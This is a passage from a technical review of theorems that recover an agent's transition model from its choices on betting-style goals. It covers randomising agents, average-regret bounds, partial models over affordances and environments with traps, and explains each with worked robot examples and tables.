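error in the recovered probability ≤ error in reading the agent's belief + error in the belief itself.

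Deeper queries reduce the first part of the error, and more training reduces the second. Richens and colleagues measured only the total. Comparing the recovered tables with the agents' own tables would have measured the reading error directly.

For the maintenance robot that wrongly puts the chance of a successful repair at 0.5, deeper queries would only narrow the range around 0.5.

To treat the result as a model of the environment, an observer therefore needs evidence from outside the queries that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues proved that a wrong model can always make a failing agent look good enough. They also give a minimum distance between the wrong model and the true one, but it is small. If an agent falls 90% short on goals of depth 201 whose best possible chance of success is 0.5, a wrong model that makes it look only 10% short must differ from the true one by at least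 about 0.001 in some transition. The model could be much further off, and the agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal it.

The variant also assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview of open problems for mathematicians, points out that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour. For example, if the robot avoids opening with "walk" whatever its goal is, it opens with "repair" even at k = 0, and the observer concludes that repairs never work. The observer could notice a problem in this extreme case by testing the action "walk". The robot never picks the branch that opens with it, so each of the three outcomes of walking gets an estimate of 1, and the estimates add up to 3 instead of 1. A mild dislike of walking would affect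 only close decisions, so the estimates might still add up to nearly 1.

### Inferring what people believe about physics

Reddy and colleagues fitted models of the environment to people's actions to look for such beliefs. They assumed that a person is more likely to choose an action the better it looks according to that person's own idea of the environment.

In their simulations, they gave an artificial user badly wrong beliefs about a grid environment, so they could check the recovered model against those beliefs. The model matched the beliefs accurately, and its accuracy improved with more tasks. The 20-state experiment did not compare the recovered model with the agent's beliefs.

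With human players, there was no table to check the fitted model against. The Lunar Lander study gave players nine tasks, one for each landing site. Reddy and colleagues described each player's idea of the game with seven physics settings, such as engine power and game speed. Players often crashed, as if they were underestimating gravity, and the fitted model had a slower game speed than the real game.

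They tested the model by using it to help the players. At each moment, the software worked out where the player's action would have led under the fitted physics, and took the action whose result in the real game came closest. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Their average rating of the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the fitted models captured some of what the players expected. But the assistance also reduced the average speed by 30%, and slower, steadier flight might have helped any beginner.

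This method requires much less of the person than the 20-state procedure does. The person just plays, without answering thousands of artificial questions or being nearly optimal in the real environment. But the observer has to assume a particular pattern of errors and a simple form for the person's beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also found that the method usually stopped working if they didn't know the rewards, which is the difficulty that *Math for AI safety* describes, seen in practice. Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the agent its goals, and they need only a limit on its errors, not a model of them.

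### Later attempts

Lu and colleagues carried out the closest later experiment. As in the earlier one, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each agent learned a table from random steps and planned with it. Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on 4,000 steps each and used their own exact-count queries.

Without filtering, the error in the recovered probabilities was high and didn't fall as the number of attempts grew, like the error floor in the 2025 results. It fell only on transitions that passed the reliability test, and fewer passed as the queries got longer. At a permitted failure rate of 0.1, 46% passed with 25 attempts and 25% with 400. At a permitted rate of 0.01, the share fell from 26% to 3%. This is what one would expect of agents with fixed mistakes.

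Lu and colleagues also report a test in a 100-state environment based on Atari video games. The mean error rose with the number of attempts. At a permitted failure rate of 0.01, it was 0.028 with 10 attempts and 0.053 with 100. Their theorem limits the error on transitions that pass at that rate to less than 0.008 with 100 attempts, so the reported averages must either include other transitions or conflict with the theorem. These averages are weak evidence that the method works in larger environments.

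Letcher and colleagues came closer to testing the claim about model-free agents. They fitted transition models to the Q-values of neural networks that had no explicit model. For the simulated arm, the Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model of the arm's movement had an error of 0.00012. This is possible because the fitting relies on the relation between the Q-values of successive states, which can hold even where the values are wrong.

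Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents on MountainCar, a game in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. One agent had goals about the car's position and the other had goals about its speed. Measured by squared error, the two recovered models were 42 times closer to each other than to the real physics. They see this as a sign that agents with very different goals can contain nearly the same model. The models could also share errors because the same fitting procedure produced both. The observer in these experiments reads the agents' Q-values, not their choices.

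As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a run of Algorithm 1 or Algorithm 2 on a neural network trained without an explicit model, an agent trained to follow temporal-logic goals, or a language-model agent. Richens and colleagues suggested trying agents with temporal-logic goals as future work, since these agents accept goals of the right form. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a collection of benchmarks for such agents, includes several that an observer could try.

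Those agents may answer the queries poorly, though. LTL2Action, one of the methods in *Jaxolotl*, learns from randomly generated goals of the form "reach this while avoiding that", and the goals get deeper as training goes on. Another, GCRL-LTL, first learns only to reach single targets, and later handles longer instructions by estimating which target to pursue next. Neither method rewards the agent for judging whether 29 or 30 successes in a hundred attempts is more likely. If such an agent gave useless answers, the observer couldn't tell whether it lacked a model of its environment or had one it couldn't apply to bets.

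Training an agent on the betting goals themselves would avoid this ambiguity, provided the researchers used counting queries, which succeed often enough to learn from. Training a model-free agent this way would directly test the theorem's central claim, especially if the researchers held back some thresholds and transitions from training to see whether the agent had learned probabilities or just memorised answers.

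Another difficulty arises when a network picks its actions at random, because a single answer may not show which action it is most likely to pick. *Math for AI safety* lists a version of this as an open problem for Richens and Everitt's related theorem about causal models. That theorem assumes unlimited exact queries, and the open problem is to find how many queries an observer would need if each one returned a single sampled action.

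## Agents that act partly at random or succeed only on average

Many trained networks choose each action by sampling from a probability distribution, so an agent given the same goal twice can choose "repair" one time and "walk" the next. Trained agents may also fail completely at a few goals, as the agents in the 20-state experiment did at every depth. The 2025 theorem covers neither case, because it requires a deterministic agent and a limit on the failure rate that holds for every goal.

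Two papers from 2026 relax these requirements. Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* lets the agent randomise but still limits its regret on every goal. Nayebi also lets the agent randomise, but limits only its average regret.

### What a mixed answer costs the agent

Suppose the maintenance robot, whose repairs work with probability p = 0.3, gets the query with ten attempts and the threshold k = 2. Opening with "walk" gives it a 0.617 chance of success, and opening with "repair" gives it 0.383. A robot that always opened with "repair" would fall 38% short of the best possible chance, while one that tossed a coin between the two would succeed half the time and fall only 19% short. At a permitted failure rate of 0.2, a deterministic robot therefore has to answer this query correctly, but a randomising robot can toss a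 coin without knowing whether p is above or below the cut-off of 0.259.

Choosing the worse branch half the time lowers the chance of success by half as much as always choosing it. So if the observer looks only at which opening the agent is more likely to pick, a randomising agent with failure rate δ constrains p as much as a deterministic agent with failure rate 2δ. The more likely opening must be the better one whenever the better branch's chance of success is above 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.625 at δ = 0.2.

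Cifuentes needs δ to be below 1/2 because a robot that tosses a coin for every action meets the bound at δ = 0.5, even though it answers the same way in every environment. Random movement is good enough for the later steps of these goals, and the first toss picks each branch half the time, so the robot succeeds with probability exactly 0.5 on every counting query, whatever p is. No agent can succeed with probability above 1, so the robot never falls more than 50% short of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues can allow any δ below 1 only because a deterministic agent can't split its choices between the branches in this way.

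Cifuentes attributes the limit to using goals with two alternatives. Goals with ten alternatives, each with its own opening, might raise it. If one alternative were nearly certain to succeed, an agent that guessed among the ten would have only about a tenth of the best possible chance of success.

### Reading the probability from the mixture

For each threshold k, the observer finds how likely the agent is to start with "walk" and with "repair". At k = n, "at most n successes" is certain, so the agent has to favour "repair". At lower thresholds, its preference may change several times. Cifuentes estimates p as x/n, where x is the largest threshold at which "walk" is at least as likely as "repair", or −1 if there is no such threshold.

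He illustrates the method with p = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0.2. The table shows what these values require of a robot whose repairs work 35% of the time. The last column follows from his inequality for the agent's choice probabilities.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better opening | Smallest permitted probability of the better opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.882 | walk | 0.77 |
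| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | walk | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | walk | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | repair | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | repair | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.878 | 0.122 | repair | 0.77 |

The robot must favour "walk" up to k = 5 and "repair" from k = 8 onward. At 6 and 7 it may favour either, because the better branch's chance is below 0.625. The last threshold at which it favours "walk" can therefore be 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35 respectively. In Cifuentes's figure, where the robot's probabilities are filled in at random within the permitted range, x is 6.

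His general bound on the error is

|x/n − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

In the example this comes to 0.23, while the largest possible error is 0.10. The logarithm comes from Bernstein's inequality, under which the chance of a count far from the average falls exponentially with the distance. L grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2, but slowly, from 0.98 at δ = 0.2 to 3.9 at δ = 0.49.

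Cifuentes notes that his bound has larger constants than the original and depends on δ in a worse way. Part of this comes from using x/n as the estimate. For a deterministic agent that changes its answer once, the switching point k* is x + 1. For example, a perfect robot with p = 0.3 and ten attempts has x = 2, so x/n is 0.2, while (x + 1)/n is 0.3, the correct value. The original proof, which uses Chebyshev's inequality, also works for (x + 1)/n if δ is replaced by 2δ. The error is then at most √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − 2δ))), which is zero for impossible and certain outcomes. The table compares the bounds for p = 0.3 and a hundred attempts.

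| Failure rate δ | Deterministic agent, original bound | Randomising agent, Cifuentes's bound for x/n | Randomising agent, Chebyshev bound for (x + 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.059 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.324 |

Bernstein's inequality helps when δ is close to the limit of 1/2, or at δ = 0.4 with longer queries. For moderate failure rates, randomising makes the observer's task only slightly harder.

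Cifuentes concludes that agents can replace some of what they learn about their environment with randomness, but not all of it. He compares this to testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test makes random choices and relies on simple facts about arithmetic, whereas the deterministic AKS algorithm needs deeper mathematics. The robot that tosses a coin at k = 2 replaces a little of its learning in this way. Randomness can replace less of the learning as queries get longer, because the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any fixed δ below 1/2.

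The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact choice probabilities. An observer who sees only sampled actions can estimate them by repeating each query and counting the answers, provided the agent makes a fresh random choice each time. After a hundred repeats, the share of "walk" answers is typically within 0.05 of the true probability and seldom more than 0.1 away. An error of 0.1 could make an opening action with a true probability of 0.4 look like the favourite, which has the same effect for the observer as raising the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.25. A binary search over a hundred attempts then takes about 700 queries for each transition.

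The related theorem on causal models has an open problem about sampled answers. *Math for AI safety* suggests starting with two-variable diagrams, for which researchers can compute exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

### From average regret to the probability of a bad bet

Repeating queries does not help when an agent fails every time on a few of them. Nayebi addresses this case in a paper published in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. He assumes only that the agent's shortfall is small when averaged over every combination of state, action, outcome and threshold.

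The proof starts from a lemma about a single bet. Let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and let the margin m be the amount by which the better bet's chance of success exceeds 1/2. The two chances in a counting query add up to 1, so the better bet succeeds with chance 1/2 + m and the worse one with 1/2 − m. If the agent makes no later mistakes, then

shortfall = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

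Later mistakes can only increase the shortfall, so a small shortfall always limits w. Solving the same relation for the probability of the better opening gives Cifuentes's inequality for the choice probabilities.

For the robot with p = 0.3 and ten attempts, the better bet at k = 1 has a 0.851 chance of success, and the factor 4m/(1 + 2m) is 0.82. If the robot's shortfall on this query is 0.04, it makes the worse bet at most 5% of the time. At k = 2 the factor is 0.38, so with the same shortfall it makes the worse bet at most about 11% of the time. If the two bets had chances of 0.51 and 0.49, the factor would be 0.04, and the robot could always make the worse bet without exceeding a shortfall of 0.04.

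Nayebi therefore picks a minimum margin γ between 0 and 1/2 and treats the queries below it separately. For the other queries, at γ = 1/4, the better bet wins with probability at least 0.75, and the agent picks the worse bet with probability at most 1.5 times the shortfall.

### An estimate that uses every threshold

When only the robot's average regret is bounded, the observer can't rely on a single change in its answers. Suppose the robot answers a hundred-attempt query perfectly at every threshold except k = 90, where it bets on more than 90 successes. Cifuentes's estimate, which depends on the last threshold that favours "walk", would be 0.90, but this mistake adds only about 0.01 to the robot's average regret over the 101 thresholds.

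Nayebi instead adds up the agent's probabilities of opening with "walk" over all thresholds from 0 to n, subtracts one half and divides by n. He replaces a result below 0 with 0 and a result above 1 with 1. A perfect agent opens with "walk" at every threshold below the median and nowhere else, so the sum equals the median and the estimate is the same as in Algorithm 1. The robot's mistake at k = 90 raises the sum from 30 to 31 and the estimate from 0.295 to 0.305.

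The same sum works for a robot that hedges. Suppose that, with ten attempts, it opens with "walk" with the following probabilities.

| Threshold k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging robot | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |

The hedging robot's sum is 2.9, which gives an estimate of 0.24, compared with 3 and 0.25 for the perfect robot. The hedging robot walks too rarely at k = 1 and 2 and too often at k = 3 and 4, so its errors nearly cancel. Its average regret is 0.034.

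The observer doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. Asking the agent once at each threshold and counting the "walk" answers gives the right sum on average. With a hundred attempts, the typical sampling error in p is at most 0.05, even if the agent tosses a coin at every threshold. But binary search no longer works, because the observer needs an answer at every threshold to estimate the sum.

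### The bound

To bound the error for a given transition, Nayebi compares the sum with the median that a perfect agent would produce:

1. The two differ by no more than the total probability of worse bets over all thresholds.
2. At thresholds with a margin of at least γ, the lemma limits this probability to the shortfall divided by c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).
3. At the other thresholds, the agent may bet in any way. The Chebyshev inequality shows that they all lie within t standard deviations of np, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), so there are few of them.
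4. The median is within 1 of np, so dividing by n turns the difference into an error in p.

Averaging over all transitions gives

average error ≤ 2t × average of √(p(1 − p)/n) + (average regret)/c + a term of order 1/n.

The third step's upper bound on the number of thresholds with small margins is loose. For p = 0.3, a hundred attempts and γ = 1/4, the bound is about 18, but there are only six such thresholds, from 27 to 32. Nayebi acknowledges that sharper binomial inequalities would improve the constants.

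The middle term does not depend on n. The table compares Cifuentes's bound for an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 on every query to Nayebi's bound for an average regret of 0.04, with γ = 1/4. Both columns use p = 0.5, where the bounds are largest.

| Attempts n | Error of each estimate, failure rate 0.04 on every query | Average error, average regret 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.12 |
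| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0.062 |

As queries get longer, the first bound falls to zero, while the second levels off at 0.06. Moving γ closer to 1/2 lowers this floor towards 0.04 but makes t larger, so it helps only with very long queries. At γ = 0.45, for example, the floor is 0.042, but the bound at 10,000 attempts is worse than at γ = 1/4.

### Why the floor is real

No better proof could remove the floor, because an agent can make a fixed mistake and still have low average regret. Suppose the robot takes the chance of a successful repair to be 0.31 instead of 0.3. Its failure rate approaches 1 as queries get longer, but it bets wrongly only at thresholds between about 0.30n and 0.31n, 1% of the total. Its average regret on this transition is about 0.002 at a hundred attempts and 0.007 at ten thousand, and it levels off at 0.01.

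On long queries, this robot's average regret is about the same size as the error in its belief. Assuming a fixed failure rate at every depth rules out agents with such errors, but a bound on average regret allows them, so the error can stay about as large as their average regret. The average bound fits real agents better but gives a weaker guarantee.

A bound on average regret also guarantees less about rare outcomes. A robot that ignores the one-in-a-thousand blown fuse has a failure rate of 0.99 on one of the queries with 5,000 attempts, but its average regret on that transition is at most about 0.001. An evaluator who looks at averages would hardly notice the failure.

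Nayebi's bound is of little use unless the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states. For example, in an environment with 20 states and five equally likely outcomes for each action, an agent that treats every outcome as impossible would have an average regret of about 0.04 at a hundred attempts. The bound then guarantees an average error of at most 0.06, but estimating every transition probability as 0 gives an average error of only 0.05. The figure of 0.04 that Richens and colleagues used in their plot is not comparable, because they averaged over streak queries.

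An evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging regret over a single transition's queries instead of the whole table. Nayebi's proof allows this because it bounds the error for each transition by the average regret over that transition's thresholds before averaging over transitions. Someone who mainly cares whether repairs work can therefore measure regret on the repair queries alone and bound the error in the estimated probability that a repair works.

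Neither premise is enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi proves this even for an agent that is optimal on every query. For example, two environments can both give the robot a working machine half the time, whether it repairs or walks. In environment A, a hidden coin toss alone decides whether the machine starts. In environment B, the machine starts on heads if the robot repairs and on tails if it walks. The transition tables are identical, but if the robot repaired and the machine started, walking would also have worked in A and would have failed in B.

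### Which premise an evaluator can check

An evaluator can estimate average regret by drawing queries at random from the family, running the agent once on each and counting the failures. The best possible chance of success on each query depends on the unknown p but can't be above 1, so the expected share of failures is at least the average regret. The difference is small for long queries. With p = 0.3, a perfect robot would fail on about 3.6% of randomly chosen thresholds at a hundred attempts and 1.2% at a thousand. If the true share of failures is about 4%, the share measured over 10,000 trials would typically be within 0.2 percentage points of it.

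As with the original theorem, an evaluator who ran these trials could count the outcomes instead of using the agent's choices. The choices would still help an outside observer if, for example, a developer published an agent's average regret but kept the test records private.

No sample of trials can confirm the worst-case premise. A thousand randomly chosen queries without a serious failure show that such failures are rare, but one untested query on which the agent always fails would still make its worst-case failure rate 1. An evaluator would have to test every query many times. At a hundred attempts, the robot's family has 1,818 queries, which might be manageable, but the 20-state environment has 202,000.

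The simulated-arm experiment by Letcher and colleagues offers some evidence that an agent's average performance, which developers measure anyway, also indicates how accurate its recovered model is. Across their networks, the rank correlation between an agent's average score and the error of its recovered model was −0.98. But no theorem bounds the error in terms of the average score, and larger network size may have improved both the score and the model's accuracy.

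## A robot agent that can use only some of its actions

An agent may be consistently better at some actions than others, and its average score can hide this. For example, a robot arm that stacks blocks may move loose blocks reliably but fail whenever it tries to pull one out from under another. In February 2026, Khimya Khetarpal and a team at Google DeepMind that included Richens published a version of the 2025 theorem for agents like this. It lets an observer recover a transition model that covers only the actions the agent can use.

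### Intents, affordances and partial models

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment allows a particular creature to do. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines the idea mathematically, using intents. An action's intent is the distribution over next states that it should bring about. The action succeeds in a state if the actual distribution is within a user-chosen tolerance of the intended one. The affordances are the pairs of state and action in which the action succeeds.

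If the intent is a single outcome, the distance between the two distributions is the chance of missing that outcome. Suppose the arm's action is "move the red block onto the green one", the intent is that red ends up on green, and the tolerance is 0.1. The action counts as an affordance wherever it works at least 90% of the time. That may include every arrangement with nothing on top of either block, and none with red at the bottom of a stack. Affordances don't depend on rewards. In an example from the 2020 paper, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed.

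A partial model is a transition model with entries only for the affordances. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements of stacks, and the arm has nine possible moves, since each block can go to the table or onto either of the others. That makes 117 pairs of arrangement and move. If we leave out moves that involve a covered block or change nothing, 30 pairs remain.

*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extends these definitions to options, which are actions that take several steps, such as driving a taxi to a passenger. It also distinguishes models that cover only some states and actions from models that predict only some features of what happens next. The 2026 theorem concerns the first kind and allows multi-step actions, so its transition probability p is the chance that a whole move ends in a given arrangement. The recovered table contains no information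 about what happens while the arm is moving.

### The theorem

The agent's tasks have the same form as the goals in the 2025 theorem, and again the agent is deterministic and the environment is communicating. At least one state must allow two different actions, so that the agent's first action can serve as its answer.

Khetarpal's team defines the agent's regret on a task as the best possible chance of success minus the agent's own chance. The comparison is with the best agent that has the same affordances, so the arm loses nothing for lacking a skill it was never supposed to have. An agent is competent up to depth N if, for a task drawn from those up to that depth,

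chance that the regret exceeds ζ < q.

Here ζ is the regret the definition allows, and q limits how often the agent may exceed it. (The published version uses δ instead of q.) The 2025 definition had no q because it allowed no exceptions.

The theorem applies to every affordance and every outcome of it, including the failed ones. From the agent's policy, an observer can compute an estimate p̂ such that, for any ε above 0,

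chance that |p̂ − p| ≥ φ + ε is at most ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

The proof requires q to be below 1/2. The published statement uses n both for the goal depth and in the bound, but in the proof the n in the bound is the number of attempts, so the agent has to be competent on goals up to depth 2n + 1.

### Regret as a difference

Richens and colleagues measured the agent's shortfall as a fraction of the best possible chance of success. Using a difference instead has little effect on the counting queries, because the chances of the two branches add up to 1. For these queries, a permitted difference of ζ is equivalent to a failure rate of δ = 2ζ/(1 + ζ), so ζ = 0.1 corresponds to δ = 0.18. Substituting this formula for δ into the 2025 bound and replacing p(1 − p) with its largest value, 1/4, gives φ.

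The two measures differ greatly on difficult goals. If the best possible chance of success is 0.01, an agent that always fails has a regret of only 0.01, although its failure rate is 1. Real agents can therefore meet the new condition much more easily on long, fragile tasks. The streak queries of Algorithm 2 would be useless under it, because near the switching point both streaks are so unlikely that every answer has almost no regret.

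### How the proof adapts the queries

The observer asks the same counting queries as before, with the arm's moves in place of single-step actions. If the regret is at most ζ, the branch that the agent picks must have a probability of success of at least (1 − ζ)/2. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the agent can give a wrong answer only for thresholds in a band around np, and φ is the greatest distance from np to an edge of that band, divided by n.

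With exceptions, the agent may also give wrong answers far from the band, so the observer can't rely on the first change of answer. Suppose the maintenance robot, with p = 0.3 and ten attempts, answers correctly except that it opens with "repair" at k = 0. A one-by-one search would stop there and estimate p as 0. Khetarpal's team instead has the observer collect all the answers and pick the switching point that disagrees with the fewest of them. A switch at 3 disagrees with one answer and a switch at 0 disagrees with two, so the observer still arrives at 0.3. (The published formula has the two answers the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would turn a perfect robot's answers into an estimate of 1.)

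For this method to place the switch far outside the band, at least half of the answers in between must be wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability at most q, independently of the others, the chance that at least half of m answers are wrong is at most ρᵐ. Summing over all distances of at least nε thresholds gives ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ). The same can happen on the other side of the band, so the right-hand side should be twice the published value, which doesn't affect how fast it shrinks.

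### What decays exponentially

The probability that the recovered model's error exceeds φ by more than a fixed amount decays exponentially, but the part of the error given by φ shrinks only like 1/√n, as in the 2025 theorem. Khetarpal's team is therefore wrong to conclude that the model differs from the truth by "an error that decays exponentially". The table shows the guarantee for ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, including the missing factor of 2.

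| Attempts n | φ | Extra margin ε | Error exceeded with probability below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.08 | 0.135 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0008 | 0.0063 |

The exponential decay also depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. A deterministic agent in a fixed environment always gives the same answers, so the probability in the theorem can only describe how its mistakes are distributed over the queries. Agents with a wrong belief make mistakes in clusters. With 10,000 attempts, the robot that believes p is 0.31 instead of 0.3 exceeds a regret of 0.1 on 94 of the 10,000 thresholds. These are less than 1% of the total, but they are all adjacent, just above the correct switching point. With q = 0.01, the chance of an error of 0.01 under the theorem would be about 1 in 10³¹, yet this robot's answers always produce exactly that error.

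Without independence, the observer still gets a weaker guarantee. If the agent exceeds ζ on at most a fraction q of the queries for a transition, the switching point can't move more than 2qn thresholds outside the band, because at least half of the answers between the band and the switching point have to be wrong. The error is then at most φ + 2q. The 2q term doesn't shrink with longer queries, much like the floor in Nayebi's bound for average regret.

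The fraction must also be measured over these queries, not over all possible tasks. The queries are a vanishingly small part of those tasks, so an agent could fail every query and still do well on almost any task drawn at random. The proof avoids this problem by applying the limit q to each query separately.

### The tabletop experiments

The experiments use a simulated table on which a gripper has to move blocks close together. Khetarpal's team used a pre-trained language model as a simulator instead of training an agent. The "full" model received a description of the table, a move and four worked examples, and predicted the next arrangement. In the "partial" version, the language model first listed the possible moves using four written rules, one of which was that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. It then predicted the results of those moves only. In a third version, a program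 listed the possible moves correctly.

A search procedure used each model to look for a rewarding sequence of moves. It ran at most four simulations from each state, and each simulation was up to ten states long. The results are averages over four runs.

| Blocks | Model | Average reward in search | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | full | 0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
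| 3 | partial | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| 3 | partial, moves listed by program | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |
| 5 | full | 0.09 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| 5 | partial | 0.22 | 2.2 | 40 | 5 |

The partial model needed fewer simulations but no fewer calls to the language model, because listing the moves also takes calls. When carried out in the simulator, the partial model's plans earned more reward than the full model's with five blocks (1.56 against 0.79) and with seven (0.21 against −0.84). The results with seven blocks varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.62 for the partial model.

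These experiments don't test the recovery theorem. The team asked the language model directly for its predictions and never gave it an either-or query. They also didn't measure its regret on the theorem's tasks or compare its predictions with the true transition probabilities. People wrote the rules for which moves to consider, so the gaps in the partial model came from the prompt, not from limits on an agent's competence.

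The results are more relevant to the team's second theorem, which is about search. If only one sequence of L moves solves a task, random search needs about 20ᴸ tries with 20 possible moves but 4ᴸ if it is limited to 4 of them. For five moves, that is 3.2 million tries versus 1,024. But if the four moves leave out one that the task requires, the search never succeeds. The theorem describes a search that sometimes tries the other moves and needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many tries as the best mixture of the two sets, which is about 35 times as many for five moves.

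### Asking a language model or watching its choices

Asking a language model for a prediction is much simpler than inferring one from its choices, but the two methods could give different answers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared them on medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the decision helps predict the true diagnosis even when the stated probability is known, the model has used information missing from its stated probability. They found such gaps, but they were small for the strongest models.

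Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions, including bets at stated odds. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from one kind of answer, predicted the other kind well. Weaker models were much less consistent.

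Changing the odds of a bet has the same purpose as changing the threshold k, since the point at which the model switches its choice shows its belief. With a capable language model, an observer might therefore offer a few one-off bets on whether a move will work, or ask the model directly, instead of setting a goal that involves a hundred attempts. Neither method shows whether the belief is true. The cases in both studies also concerned hidden facts or other people's results, not the effects of the model's own actions.

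### Reading a table with gaps

If the block-stacking arm is competent with its 30 usable pairs of arrangement and move, an observer can estimate 30 rows of the table. Each row gives the probability of each of the 13 arrangements after that move, and errors in one row don't spread to another. The observer can use these rows to predict the outcome of any plan made up of usable moves.

The recovery procedure doesn't show where the arm lacks affordances. If the observer asks the arm to bet on pulling the red block out from under two others, the procedure will still return a number, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its accuracy. The observer has to know the affordances in advance or test for them, and the reliability test by Lu and colleagues needs an outside estimate of the true probabilities.

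An empty row also doesn't mean that nothing can happen there. Khetarpal and colleagues (2020) treat state-action pairs outside the affordances as impossible when planning. This is reasonable for choosing the arm's next move, but someone checking for accidents also needs to know that the stack could fall if the arm tugs at a buried block.

The observer can also learn about unreliable actions. At a tolerance of 0.2, walking from the broken machine to the office is an affordance for the maintenance robot, since it works 90% of the time, but repairing, which works only 30% of the time, is not. A robot that knows the 30% figure can still bet perfectly on repairs, and the proof uses only the robot's bets. Leaving out unreliable actions would therefore discard rows that the observer could have recovered.

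The agent still needs enough usable actions to repeat an attempt. An arm that could stack blocks but not unstack them could put the red block on the green one only once.

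## Environments that are unbounded, have traps or change

An environment can also stop even a fully skilled agent from repeating an attempt. Richens and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the environment is finite and communicating and that its transition probabilities never change. They describe such environments as the simplest non-trivial ones. Without these assumptions, the procedure can return a wrong table even from a perfect agent, often with no sign of an error.

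The requirement of at least two actions is milder, since the agent needs them only to signal its choice. Nayebi also assumes that two actions have different effects in at least one state, but the betting argument doesn't seem to need this, because the goals refer to the opening actions by name.

### Traps

The binomial formula holds because the robot always returns to the broken machine after each attempt. Suppose instead that a repair attempt works with probability 0.3, changes nothing with probability 0.3, and permanently jams the robot's arm in the machine with probability 0.4.

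To complete n attempts, the robot has to avoid a jam in the first n − 1, which has probability 0.6ⁿ⁻¹. A jam on the last attempt counts as a failure, because the robot doesn't have to go anywhere afterwards. If the robot reaches the last attempt, each earlier attempt succeeded with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the last one succeeds with probability 0.3. Both branches of a query contain the factor 0.6ⁿ⁻¹, so it cancels when the robot compares them.

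Given that the robot completes ten attempts, the chance of at most 4 successes is 0.43 and the chance of at most 5 is 0.67. A perfect robot therefore switches at 5, so the observer estimates p as 0.5 instead of 0.3. With a hundred attempts, the robot switches at 50. The theorem's bound for a perfect agent would be 0.046 at that depth, but the error is still 0.2, and longer queries don't reduce it.

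More generally, let R be the best chance of getting back to the tested state after a given outcome. As queries get longer, the estimate for an outcome approaches

(its p × its R) / (the sum of p × R over all outcomes).

In a finite communicating environment, every R is 1, so the formula gives p. For the jamming robot, R is 0 after a jam and 1 otherwise, which gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5.

The observer also misses the jam. If the tested outcome is "jammed", the robot can complete the attempts with no jam at all (chance 0.6ⁿ) or with a single jam on the last attempt (chance 0.6ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.4). The first is more likely, so the robot switches at k = 0, and the observer estimates the chance of a jam as 0. The three estimates, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, add up to 1, so they look like a valid row of the table. For safety checks, this is worse than missing rare outcomes, since the jam happens in 40% of repairs and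 the agent can't recover from it.

The observer can avoid the problem by comparing a single repair with an action that carries no such risk. Walking from the broken machine to the office fails with chance 0.1, and the observer can learn this from ordinary queries because the robot can always walk back. The chance of at least one failure is 0.271 in three walks, 0.344 in four and 0.410 in five. A perfect robot would rather bet on one repair working than on a failure in three walks, but it would rather bet on a failure in four, so p is between 0.271 and 0.344. It would also rather bet on a jam after one repair than on a failure in four walks, but it would rather bet on a failure in five, so the chance of a jam is between 0.344 and 0.410. Longer series of walks would give finer comparisons.

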